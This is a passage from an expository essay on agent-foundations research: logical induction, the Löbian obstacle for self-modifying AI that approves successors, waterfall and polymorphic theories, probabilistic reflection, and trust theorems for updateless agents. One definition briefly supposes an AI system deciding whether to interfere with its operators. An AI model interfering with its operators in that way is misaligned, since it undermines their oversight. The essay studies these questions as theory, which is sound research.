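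On any day, many ways of calling sentences true or false are still compatible with what the deductive process has proved. Write $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ for the set of these "worlds" on day $n$. They have to respect "and", "or" and "not", but they may contain contradictions that nobody has discovered yet. In each world $\mathbb W$ the trader's cash and shares have a definite value. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of all these values,

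$$\Big\{\,\mathbb W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\mathbb P)\Big)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ \mathbb W\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)\Big\},$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a finite amount and can gain without end. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a *logical inductor*.

Suppose the market always sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it makes 50 cents a day forever.

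A trader can profit even from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "$A$ or $B$" but neither $A$ nor $B$. A trader buys ten shares of $A$ at 20 cents and ten of $B$ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. The market can stop such trades only by making its prices consistent.

The word "efficient" can be defined in more than one way. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, notes that the definition does not depend crucially on this particular limit on the traders' computing time.

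### Betting on distant digits of π

The digits of π show how the criterion produces sensible probabilities. Let the $n$th sentence state that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the positions grow so fast that the digits soon become impractical to calculate. Assume one in ten of these digits is a 7 and no efficient method can pick out a group of them with a different proportion of 7s.

Now suppose the market keeps pricing each new sentence at 30 cents. A trader starts with $1 and always sells half as many shares as it has dollars. On its first bet it sells half a share and receives 15 cents. If the digit is not a 7, it now has $1.15. If it is a 7, the trader pays out 50 cents and has 65 cents left. After ten bets, one of them lost, it has

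$$1.15^{9}\times 0.65\approx 2.29$$

dollars. It can never lose more than its original dollar, and in the long run its wealth grows without limit, so the market is exploitable. At a price of 10 cents the same ten bets would leave it with about 85 cents.

If the price stays above 10 cents, a trader can make money with some smaller bet against the sentences, and if it stays below, the trader can make money by buying. The price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ must therefore approach 10 cents. The trader has to wait for each bet to settle before placing the next, since otherwise it could have thousands of bets open at once and lose them all. *Asymptotic Convergence* took the same precaution against the gambler. Once the deductive process works out a digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves to zero or one dollar.

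### Why such prices exist

Since traders react to prices, it is not obvious that any prices are safe from exploitation. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Buyers then make money below 50 cents, because the sentence is true, and sellers make money at 50 cents or more, because it is false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make money at every price, just as the program $q$ made every attempt to predict it fail.

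Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys one share at 49 cents and sells one at 51 cents must trade nothing at some price in between, and the market sets that price. If a trader buys at every price, the market can set the price at $1, and the trader can't gain because a share is never worth more than that.

The same method works for many sentences and many traders. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders from a list of all efficient traders to a single "supertrader", which combines their trades. Each trader's losses have to stay within a budget, because otherwise one trader's losses could offset another's winnings. The algorithm then sets prices at which the supertrader has essentially nothing to gain. Every efficient trader eventually joins, so none of them can exploit the market.

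### Solved, or replaced by a better problem

*Logical Induction* lists 17 desiderata from the literature, many of them decades old. Its algorithm was built to satisfy two of them, and most of the others follow from those.

| Desiderata | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Computability; resistance to efficient Dutch books | Built in |
| Ten others, including coherence in the limit, calibration, learning of frequencies and non-dogmatism | Proved from the first two |
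| Gaifman inductivity | Impossible in combination with the others |
| Efficient use of computing; attention to the questions that matter for a decision | Not met |
| Sensible answers about impossible suppositions; proper credit for old evidence | Unclear |

The proofs often consist of describing a trader. To show that prices settle down, suppose that one fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could then buy at the low price and sell at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time.

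Non-dogmatism needs a slightly more complicated argument. Suppose PA cannot refute a sentence, and a trader with $1 buys one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader never spends more than $1. If the price fell to zero, the trader would end up with unlimited shares, each worth $1 in a world that PA can never rule out. The price must therefore stop somewhere above zero.

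These theorems come close to solving the first of the 2014 problems. A logical inductor's limiting prices form a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories, and its daily prices are a computable approximation to that distribution. The daily prices also come to reflect logical relationships long before anyone proves the individual cases. Coherence in the limit alone did not guarantee this.

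Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the second problem. Nobody had said what made a prior "satisfactory", and their new criterion in effect proposes what the word should mean. As with Solomonoff induction and AIXI, nobody stated the problem precisely until there was a solution. The best evidence for the proposal is that it implies ten properties the algorithm was not designed to have. Philosophers and mathematicians had asked for most of these properties long before 2016, so Garrabrant and colleagues could not have chosen them to make their result look good.

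Someone who shares Hutter's taste in priors can still object to giving up Gaifman inductivity. For example, every proof that a reasoner checks supports the claim that PA contains no proof of 2 + 2 = 5, so Gaifman inductivity requires the reasoner to become nearly certain of the claim eventually. But PA cannot prove the claim if it is consistent, so a logical inductor over PA never becomes fully certain of it. Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that some property had to be given up, but it doesn't show that Gaifman inductivity was the right one.

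A more serious weakness is that the criterion concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its beliefs are ruined on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to zero. A reasoner that produced nonsense for its first trillion days could therefore satisfy the definition, and no real reasoner will run for that long. Their own algorithm arguably does better than this, but they describe its convergence bounds as poor and the algorithm as impractical.

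In 2015 Soares named five big open problems, including "asymptotically good reasoning under logical uncertainty", and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In a Q&A on the EA Forum a month after the paper appeared (MIRI, 2016), he counted logical induction as serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of them. This made him more confident in MIRI's approach, though outside reviewers had found the preliminary results unimpressive. But he also said that logical induction "isn't that big a result" and is not a tool for aligning AI systems.

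His two judgments are compatible because the problem he had named required only good reasoning in the long run, and the result is excellent by that standard. But an AI system also has to decide which calculations are worth doing, and a logical inductor has no method for this. The criterion did not solve the problem of logical counterfactuals either, since agents built from logical inductors can still reason spuriously.

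### Later criteria

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer addressed the missing part in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a long series of choices, some of which depend on facts it can't calculate in time. Efficient hypotheses recommend options and predict their rewards. A rational agent, by their definition, keeps testing each hypothesis and follows those whose recommendations deliver the predicted rewards. If it can repeatedly choose between a fixed payment and a bet on a distant digit of π, it learns to value the bet at its average payoff. This criterion applies directly to choices and doesn't require probabilities for every sentence, but it too concerns long-run behavior.

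Philosophers have continued to work on the prior itself. Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic that could express scientific hypotheses and that a machine could use. Mercier and colleagues tried to rescue this program by requiring certainty only about what is provable, whereas Gaifman and Snir had required certainty about everything true. The resulting probabilities are definable in arithmetic but still not computable, and Mercier and colleagues think that no fully satisfying framework for computable priors over arithmetic exists yet. Logical induction is consistent with this view, because its computable daily prices become fully coherent only in the limit, and the limiting prices are not computable.

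### The problem before and after 2016

In 2014, researchers had formalized parts of the problem of logical uncertainty but not the problem as a whole. Anyone could check whether a proposed prior was coherent or approximable, and Sawin and Demski's result shows how much researchers could learn from a precise sub-question. But the criterion for success was a list of desiderata, some of them incompatible, so an outsider could find fault with a proposal but could not establish that it was good enough.

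The problem has had a complete definition since 2016, and a competent mathematician can check a proof that an algorithm meets it. The problem now does as well as the questions about modal agents on the first two tests, and it does much better on fidelity because the definition covers every sentence of arithmetic and explains a wide range of good reasoning. But Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know what makes such reasoning "reliable and trustworthy" in a highly capable AI system. The criterion places no requirement on any particular day, whereas such a system has to be reliable on the day someone uses it.

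## Trusting a successor that reasons as you do: the Löbian obstacle

An AI system most needs to reason reliably when it is about to do something hard to undo, such as replacing itself with a more capable version. It cannot predict everything the new version will do. Anyone who could have predicted all of Deep Blue's moves could have played chess as well as Deep Blue, but its programmers could expect it to win without predicting its moves.

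In a 2013 paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this observation into a requirement, the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent should be able to approve a successor by reasoning about its design, without predicting its particular actions. This rules out backward induction, the textbook planning method, which settles every later choice before making the first. They also wanted agents to approve successors much like themselves, which would approve similar successors in turn. They called this tiling, because the pattern repeats.

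### The obstacle, line by line

In the 2013 model, an agent has a goal $G$ and reasons in a formal theory $T$, such as Peano arithmetic (PA). It takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action achieves $G$. The model is a simple version of the common suggestion that an AI system should adopt new code only with a proof that the code is safe.

Suppose the agent considers building a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Let $b$ be the statement that the successor takes a certain action, and let $\Box A$ mean that $T$ proves $A$. The argument for building it has four lines:

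1. If the agent builds the successor, the successor will take some action $b$.
2. The successor takes that action only if $\Box(b\to G)$, because its code contains this rule.
3. $\Box(b\to G)\to(b\to G)$, because whatever $T$ proves is true.
4. Therefore the successor's action achieves $G$, and so does building the successor.

The agent can establish the first two lines by reading the successor's code. The problem is line 3, the claim that $T$ is sound for sentences of the form $b\to G$. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves this claim for some action, then $T$ also proves $b\to G$ for that action. A theory that contained line 3 for every possible action would therefore prove that every possible action achieves the goal, whether or not the successor had checked it.

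In a simple example, the successor can press a green button, which achieves the goal, or a red one, which ruins everything. The agent can prove directly that green works, so it only has to rule out red. The successor presses red only if $T$ proves that red achieves the goal. The agent's designers are sure that no such proof exists, because they believe $T$ proves only truths. But a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove that any sentence lacks a proof in that theory, so the agent cannot rule out red. If the designers add this belief to $T$ as an axiom, $T$ proves that red achieves the goal.

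The agent could avoid this problem by working out exactly which button the successor will press, but that would violate the Vingean principle. Leaving its own code unchanged doesn't help either. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) treats a choice not to self-modify as a choice to have an identical successor.

That paper also restates the obstacle for agents that compare expected utilities. The agent has a default action and takes another only if it can prove that the other is at least as good. If $T$ could prove that its own proofs are sound in this setting, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that every action available to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst possible policy.

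Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the rewrite is an improvement, has the same problem and a stranger one. To prove that a rewrite is better than continuing to run its current program, it has to prove that continuing would not turn out even better. But it cannot prove its own theory consistent, so it cannot rule out that its future self will derive a contradiction, which would let it accept any proposed rewrite, and then happen to accept the best one.

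### Three generations of a weakening theory

A theory cannot vouch for itself, but it can vouch for a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be PA, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus the same axiom about $T_1$. Then:

1. The first agent reasons in $T_2$. It can prove that a successor using $T_1$ will act only on true conclusions, so it builds one.
2. The second agent reasons in $T_1$ and can trust proofs in $T_0$, so it builds a successor that uses $T_0$.
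3. The third agent reasons in $T_0$, which has no axiom about any theory's soundness. It cannot use this argument to approve a successor at all.

Fallenstein and Soares start from a stronger theory, ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), and go up to $T_7$, which allows seven rewrites. Starting from an infinitely high level wouldn't help, because the first step down from level $\omega$ (the lowest level above all the finite ones) leads to a finite level, and after that the agents can count the remaining generations.

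The loss of strength also has practical consequences. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones, and always wins. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all hydras at once. $T_1$ can prove the general statement because it can also prove that PA's proof for each height is correct. The second agent could therefore prove that a program playing the hydra game always stops, but the third could not.

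### The waterfall and the button

Another idea is to reverse the chain, so that $T_0$ trusts $T_1$, $T_1$ trusts $T_2$, and so on without end. The obvious version is inconsistent. The theories differ only in their index numbers, so adding 1 to every index turns a proof in $T_0$ into a proof in $T_1$. $T_0$ can prove this, and because it trusts $T_1$, it can also prove that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. By Löb's theorem, $T_0$ can then prove a contradiction.

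Herreshoff found a repair, known as Marcello's waterfall. Each theory trusts the next only on a condition:

$$\psi(n)\to\big(\Box_{n+1}A\to A\big)$$

where $\psi(n)$ means that the number $n$ does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. PA can check this for any given $n$, so each theory can trust its successor. But PA cannot prove it for all $n$, since that would prove ZFC consistent, and so the trick of adding 1 to every index no longer works. No theory in the sequence is weaker than PA, and the sequence never ends.

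The drawback is that $T_0$ proves something implausible. It proves that if $\psi(n)$ held for every $n$, the earlier argument would apply and $T_0$ would be inconsistent. It therefore also proves that $\psi(n)$ fails for some $n$, and hence that ZFC is inconsistent. Almost no mathematician believes this, and it would be awkward to rely on an AI system that did.

A worse fault is the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that waiting is fine because its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Its later self is in the same situation and reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. The waterfall agents have this fault, according to *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems written after a MIRI summer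 workshop.

An agent that reasons in plain ZFC presses the button at once because it cannot prove that its later self will press it. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Any way past the obstacle has to let an agent trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that each generation leaves the work to the next.

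A modified version, the consistency waterfall, strikes this balance by limiting the goals. Fallenstein had constructed an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths, in which each theory proves that the next is correct about claims of the form "at every time $t$, something holds", where a computation can check each case. "The AI never destroys the world" has this form, because if it is false, it fails at some definite time. The limit excludes goals like "the button gets pressed eventually", which can be false without failing at any particular moment.

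Fallenstein and Soares show that the method also covers some comparisons of total reward, provided that later rewards are discounted enough that those still to come eventually make almost no difference. If an action were worse than the default, adding up enough of the early rewards would show it.

### Parametric polymorphism

All these theories change from one generation to the next. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, later renamed model polymorphism, uses the same theory throughout. It adds to $T$ a symbol $\kappa$, which stands for some whole number that the theory does not specify, and the following axiom for every sentence $A$:

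$$\kappa>0\to\big(\Box_{T_\kappa}A\to A[\kappa-1]\big)$$

Here $A[\kappa-1]$ is $A$ with $\kappa$ replaced by $\kappa-1$. A proof of $A$ justifies only this slightly weaker version, and only if $\kappa$ is positive, which $T_\kappa$ cannot prove.

The goal has to be something like "the world is safe for the next $\kappa$ steps". Suppose $\kappa$ is 3. The successor acts only if it proves that its action is safe for three steps. The parent can trust this proof for two steps, and it checks the current step itself, so it covers the three steps its own rule requires. The same argument works for any $\kappa$, so the parent can approve a successor with exactly its own theory and rule.

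The theory is consistent if $T$ is true of the ordinary whole numbers. The new axiom requires nothing when $\kappa$ is 0, and if it holds with $\kappa=n$, it also holds with $\kappa=n+1$, so $\kappa$ could be any number. Someone outside the system can therefore conclude that the agents are safe for a million steps, or any other number, but the agents themselves cannot. In a discussion of a variant, Soares explained that the agents think they might be inconsistent after step $\kappa$ but "don't mind", because their goal does not extend that far.

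| Approach | Unlimited generations | Button gets pressed | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening theories | No | Yes, after a limited number of delays | Mathematical strength in each generation |
| Marcello's waterfall | Yes | No | A true belief about ZFC |
| Consistency waterfall | Yes | Only with a deadline | Goals whose failure never shows at a definite time |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Only with a deadline | Goals that do not divide into time steps; any assurance beyond $\kappa$ |

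### What others took from the problem

Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013 and that month posted *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver 2013), a response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In the paper, a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own formal theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved $A$, the machine knows that $A$ is provable but cannot conclude $A$, so it has to check the proof line by line even though it knows the check will succeed.

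Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a theory could prove "$A(n)$ holds for every $n$" whenever it proves "for every $n$, $A(n)$ is provable". Weaver also showed that no consistent theory containing PA has this property. Let $A(n)$ mean that $n$ does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory. If $n$ codes no such proof, a finite check proves $A(n)$. If $n$ does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including $A(n)$. This argument can be formalized in the theory, so the theory proves that every $A(n)$ is provable. If it had the property, it would then prove that $A(n)$ holds for every $n$ and so prove its own consistency, which a consistent theory of this kind cannot do.

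Weaver's remedy is a new predicate, "assertible", which means roughly that a sentence has a perfect justification. His system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids Löb's theorem because it has no general rule that assertible sentences are true, and it does not assume that every sentence either is or is not assertible. He then changes the rule for acting so that if $A$ licenses an action, "$A$ is assertible" does too. When the assistant reports a proof of $A$, the machine can act without concluding $A$.

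This works for an assistant that only proves theorems. Approving a successor that will act by itself is harder, because the parent has to trust all the successor's future judgments, and each act of trust adds another layer of "it is assertible that". The parent may know that a proof has some number of layers without knowing how many. *Vingean Reflection* points out that Weaver's changed rule therefore does not overcome the original obstacle.

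Weaver's answer for this case counts the layers with an endless list of constants, each greater by one than the next. Ordinary whole numbers cannot descend forever, so the constants cannot all stand for ordinary numbers, and he calls the system "admittedly nonstandard". He thought the problem of delegated action, as posed, was unlikely to have a standard solution. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver 2025) adds truth and meaningfulness to the logic and proves the combined system consistent.

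*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) also changes the logic. It argues that the usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once agents can refer to their own beliefs, and it offers two that remain consistent. An agent that acts on ordinary mathematical proofs still faces the obstacle, because provability in any theory containing PA satisfies Löb's three conditions.

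Vanessa Kosoy, who worked on the problem with no academic post or thesis, wanted a form of parametric polymorphism for agents that maximize utility. Kosoy replaced the time limit with a device that answers questions of the form "is $\kappa$ greater than $n$?" and secretly always answers yes. These agents still believed that the chain would end after $\kappa$ steps. In *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Kosoy tried to remove this belief by letting $\kappa$ stand for an infinite ordinal.

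Soares typeset the argument for the earlier, finite version to understand it better and asked for a worked example with the button. Kosoy later found that the infinite version fails because its proof subtracts one from $\kappa$, and some infinite ordinals, such as $\omega$, have no predecessor. This flaw does not affect the finite version, although its agents can procrastinate. Kosoy did not consider procrastination a severe problem, because one can restrict the agents to goals whose failure would show after a finite time.

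### A test in a theorem prover

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented part of the theory in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a MIRI research associate, had already worked with others to describe this logic inside itself, so that the outer logic could be used to reason about an inner copy. They had also proved that anything provable in the inner copy is true in every model of that copy.

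Fallenstein and Kumar built a particular model in which statements of the inner copy mean the same as the corresponding statements outside, so if the inner copy proves a statement, the statement is true. By Gödel's second theorem, the outer logic cannot prove this without an extra assumption. They assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. The inner copy may not use this assumption. If its proofs rely on $n$ such cardinals, one inside another, the outer logic has to assume $n+1$.

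Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If updates can never change the replacement mechanism, the designers need to justify trusting its proof checker only once. Otherwise, the justification has to work again for each new version. Let $\text{Safe}(t,v)$ mean that version $v$, and the versions it permits, behave safely for $t$ updates. To install $v$, the system requires a proof that for every $t$, a nest of $t$ large cardinals implies $\text{Safe}(t,v)$.

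Assuming $t+1$ cardinals is enough to trust this proof in the outer logic. Installing $v$ was itself an update, so the original system is safe for $t+1$ updates, given $t+1$ cardinals. The number of cardinals still matches the number of updates, so the argument can repeat. The designers still have to assume that nests of every finite size exist, which follows from a stronger assumption that set theorists commonly study.

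This took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. MIRI wrote that it undertook the project partly because purely theoretical work might give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie. Fallenstein and Kumar did meet difficulties that the theory had not revealed, mostly because a single definition in HOL can apply to many types of object. Their software proves the required principle for any suitable safety property, but they left an actual self-modifying system for later work.

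### Which escape would be a solution?

The Löbian obstacle is one of the best-stated items in the 2014 agenda. The agent, its rule for acting and the successor all have exact definitions, and anyone who knows Löb's theorem can check the derivation. Weaver, Kosoy and Kumar could each start from these definitions and test whether a particular construction worked.

The boxed problem in the 2014 agenda, however, is how agents can gain "very high confidence" in others that reason as they do while avoiding paradoxes of self-reference. By that wording, parametric polymorphism and the consistency waterfall, which both predate the agenda, might already have been solutions. *Vingean Reflection* acknowledges that they solve both example problems, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but calls them "by no means satisfactory" and admits that the reasons for dissatisfaction seem "insufficiently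 articulated".

The post therefore proposes stricter tests. Can an agent save effort by taking the same action it sees an exact copy of itself choose? Can it trust a theorem it wrote in a notebook last week? Will it leave itself running, or will it want to destroy or rewrite itself because it cannot prove it will stay safe?

Even these tests were unsettled. A commenter objected that, under the copying test, an agent would take any action a reliable predictor said it was about to take, because it would conclude that the action was safe. The post then added the condition that the copy had decided without imitating anyone. Parametric polymorphism passes the test of leaving itself running, but Yudkowsky argued that it fails in spirit because it trusts its later self only for being later. The post's author did not know how to state a test that would satisfy Yudkowsky. An outsider could prove that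 a construction had a property but could not tell whether MIRI would accept the construction as a solution.

The model's fidelity is moderate at best. Fallenstein and Soares concede that it is unrealistic for an agent to reason about the world through formal logic, though they expect self-improving systems to use logic when they need great confidence in a property of their successors' code. They also expect similar paradoxes to arise without proofs, but whether they arise for agents that reason with probabilities is a separate question. The model takes the goal as given, so a complete solution to the obstacle would show that successors keep pursuing $G$, but not that $G$ was a good goal to give the first agent.

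## Self-trust when proof is replaced by probability

Most agents have to act on probabilities rather than proofs. In April 2013, after a MIRI workshop, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities.

Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof. A reasoner that knows its probabilities for a sentence and its negation sum to 1 can establish something very similar about its own probabilities. It is certain that 2 + 2 is not 5, so it can also be certain that it gives 2 + 2 = 5 a probability below 1%. It can therefore accept the claim "if I give 2 + 2 = 5 a probability of at least 99%, then 2 + 2 = 5", because the first half is false. A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would then force it to accept 2 + 2 = 5, which it rejects, so that version cannot hold for this reasoner.

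The usual proof breaks down at Löb's third condition, that whatever is provable is provably provable. Let $\Box_a A$ mean that $A$ has a probability of at least $1-a$. The corresponding condition is

$$\Box_a A\to\Box_c\,\Box_{a+b}A$$

for any $b$ and $c$ above zero, however small. A reasoner that gives $A$ 95% can be nearly certain that it gives $A$ at least 94.99%. Löb's argument needs $b$ to be exactly zero.

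### Knowing one's own probabilities, almost

Armstrong's argument assumes that a reasoner can have probabilities about its own probabilities without contradiction. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had just shown how, in a paper that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as finding a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on truth. Their reflection principle holds for every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$:

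$$a<P(\varphi)<b\ \Longrightarrow\ P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1$$

The corner marks show that the reasoner is referring to $\varphi$ by name. If its probability for $\varphi$ is between 20% and 40%, for example, it is certain of that. The inequalities need to be strict because, in a version with ≤ on the left, which a reader of *walkthrough of definability of truth* queried, a reasoner whose probability was exactly 30% would have to be certain that it lay strictly between 30% and 30%.

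The small margin prevents contradictions from sentences about their own probability. Let $G$ be the sentence "the reasoner gives $G$ a probability below 30%". If the probability were below 30%, the reasoner would be certain of this and so certain of $G$, which would make the probability 100%. If it were above 30%, the reasoner would be certain that $G$ is false, which would make the probability 0%. The probability must therefore be exactly 30%. The reasoner is certain that the probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but thinks there is a 30% chance that it is slightly below 30%.

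A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist for all sentences at once, but it gives no way to calculate them. Yudkowsky wrote in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

The reasoner also cannot fully endorse itself. The principle describes the reasoner from outside, and ideally the reasoner would believe it too. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the reasoner cannot assign positive probability to both being coherent and obeying a version of the principle stated in its own language. This is much like a sound theory's inability to prove its own soundness.

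### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein's short report *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, which MIRI announced in May 2014, supports Soares and Fallenstein's view that paradoxes of self-reference also arise without proofs. It shows that agents using the framework of Christiano and his co-authors can still put off pressing the button forever.

The mechanism is easiest to see with reflective oracles, which grew out of that framework. Let $p_n$ be the probability the oracle gives to someone pressing the button at step $n$ or later, and suppose each agent presses it unless it is certain that a later agent will. If $p_n$ were below 1, $p_{n+1}$ would also be below 1, so the agent at step $n$ would press the button and $p_n$ would have to be 1, a contradiction. Every $p_n$ is therefore 1, and every agent is certain that a later one will press the button. So none of them has to press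 it, and there is no step at which the oracle's answer is shown to be wrong.

### What a logical inductor believes about its later beliefs

Logical inductors, unlike the 2013 framework, are computable, and they learn to trust their later beliefs. An inductor might assign a 10% probability to "this distant digit of π is a 7" and have learned that it will have calculated the digit by a certain day. It then assigns a 10% chance to its probability being near 1 on that day and a 90% chance to its being near 0, which averages 10%. If it learned that the later probability would be about 70%, its current probability would move towards 70%.

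This trust can fail when it is conditional on a statement that the inductor will not have settled by the later date. Suppose the digit is a 7, but the inductor will not have calculated it by tomorrow. Tomorrow's price will still be 10 cents, although the right price on that supposition is $1. An agent needs some trust of this conditional kind, because choosing an action means supposing that one takes it.

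In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski credits Sam Eisenstat with a limited tiling result for agents built from logical inductors. Over any fixed number of steps, and given some assumptions about the environment, such an agent eventually stops preferring a quick program's list of actions over its own choices. The agent must know in advance what the program would do. The proof does not cover a program that reacts to its surroundings or to the agent's beliefs, so it does not cover a successor as capable as the agent.

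*probabilistic tiling preliminary attempt*, a 2018 post by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, derives tiling for an expected utility maximizer from four assumptions:

- "I will take some action" has the same expected utility as the particular action the agent will take.
- Learning that it takes an action is never bad news for the agent about what that action leads to.
- The agent can work out any rival program's next move, so it can copy the move and need not become the rival.
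- The agent trusts its later expectations even when it supposes something now.

The first assumption already excludes a causal decision theorist who plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor. The agent treats the predictor's move as fixed, so it values heads and tails at half a point each. But it has learned that it always loses, so it values "I will take some action" at zero.

The proof also requires the relevant quantities to be exactly equal, but for a logical inductor they become equal only in the limit. A small error at each step could undermine trust in a long plan. The agent also needs to explore randomly to correct bad estimates, but the proof fails if it does.

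### What Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport give the fullest treatment in *Understanding Trust* (March 2025). They divide an agent into moments, one for each decision. One moment *trusts* another if, given a particular set of possible modifications, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier moments trust later ones even when the available modifications could remove those properties. The definition of trust also applies between different agents, such as a person deciding whether to leave an AI system's choices alone, or an AI system deciding whether to interfere with its operators.

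A policy $\pi$ gives an action for each observation. Some actions modify the agent, such as a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron. Each of these has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, such as the robot only pretending to solder. The *effective policy* $\text{eff}(\pi)$ replaces every modification with its harmless counterpart and writes the changes in behavior that the modification would have caused into the policy itself. The Policy Fairness assumption is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Without some such assumption, the environment could give agents lower utility just for not modifying themselves.

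The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi E[u\mid\pi^*=\pi]$$

For any policy $\pi$ that includes self-modification, the policy $\text{eff}(\pi)$ leads to the same behavior without self-modification, so by Policy Fairness it is just as good. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The proof is valid, but Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying". One calculation fixes every action in advance, which the Vingean principle forbids, so the agent at one time never has to trust itself at another. The principle is an informal test rather than an assumption of the theorem, and by that test the theorem, though correct, does not answer the question that motivated it.

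UDT 1.0 is a better candidate because it chooses each action separately, while still unsure what it will do elsewhere:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_a E[u\mid\pi^*(o)=a]$$

However, it has trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and must choose again, knowing this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability $r$, the expected value of pressing red is $5r$ and that of pressing green is $10(1-r)$. When $r>2/3$, it presses red, although pressing green both times would pay twice as much as pressing red both times. Such an agent would do better to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

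The second theorem excludes these cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions, judged separately, must look at least as good as the agent's own action. Suppose the agent strictly prefers to modify itself at some observation. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is as good as its actual one. Policy Coordination then implies that the harmless action in the effective policy looks at least as good as the modification, which contradicts the strict preference.

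Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this proof as well. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, and how it makes decisions plays little part in the argument.

### A proof in which the agent reasons about itself

Their third theorem gives the agent more of the work. It covers only modifications that change one other choice and cannot force further modifications. Suppose the agent could rewire itself now so that it will do $x$ later:

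1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then doing $x$ later anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of choices, an ordinary action now and any action later.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best action now followed by "whatever turns out to be the later half of the best pair". Demski and colleagues call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.
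4. The agent is certain that its later self will rate that same action highest and will take whichever action it rates highest. The value in step 3 is therefore just the value of the best ordinary action now.

So rewiring is never strictly better, and the agent does not need to know what it will do later. But step 3 requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

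The theorem also assumes an agent that can reason about its own expectations, and the 2013 framework that allows this is not computable. Logical induction could replace that framework, but UDT acts on its prior, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues illustrate what they would like instead with a predictor who flips a coin. She asks you for $10 if it lands heads, and if it lands tails she pays you $100, provided she predicts that you would have paid on heads.

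Suppose you don't know the coin's bias but see some practice flips first. If the predictor asks what you would do after those flips, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if heads has a probability below 10/11. If she instead averages over all the practice flips you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and use your prior. UDT gives the right answer in each case. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its early mathematical guesses the same way, relying on later calculations unless there is a good reason not to. It is not clear what would count as an observation when an agent is only thinking.

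### Work since March 2025
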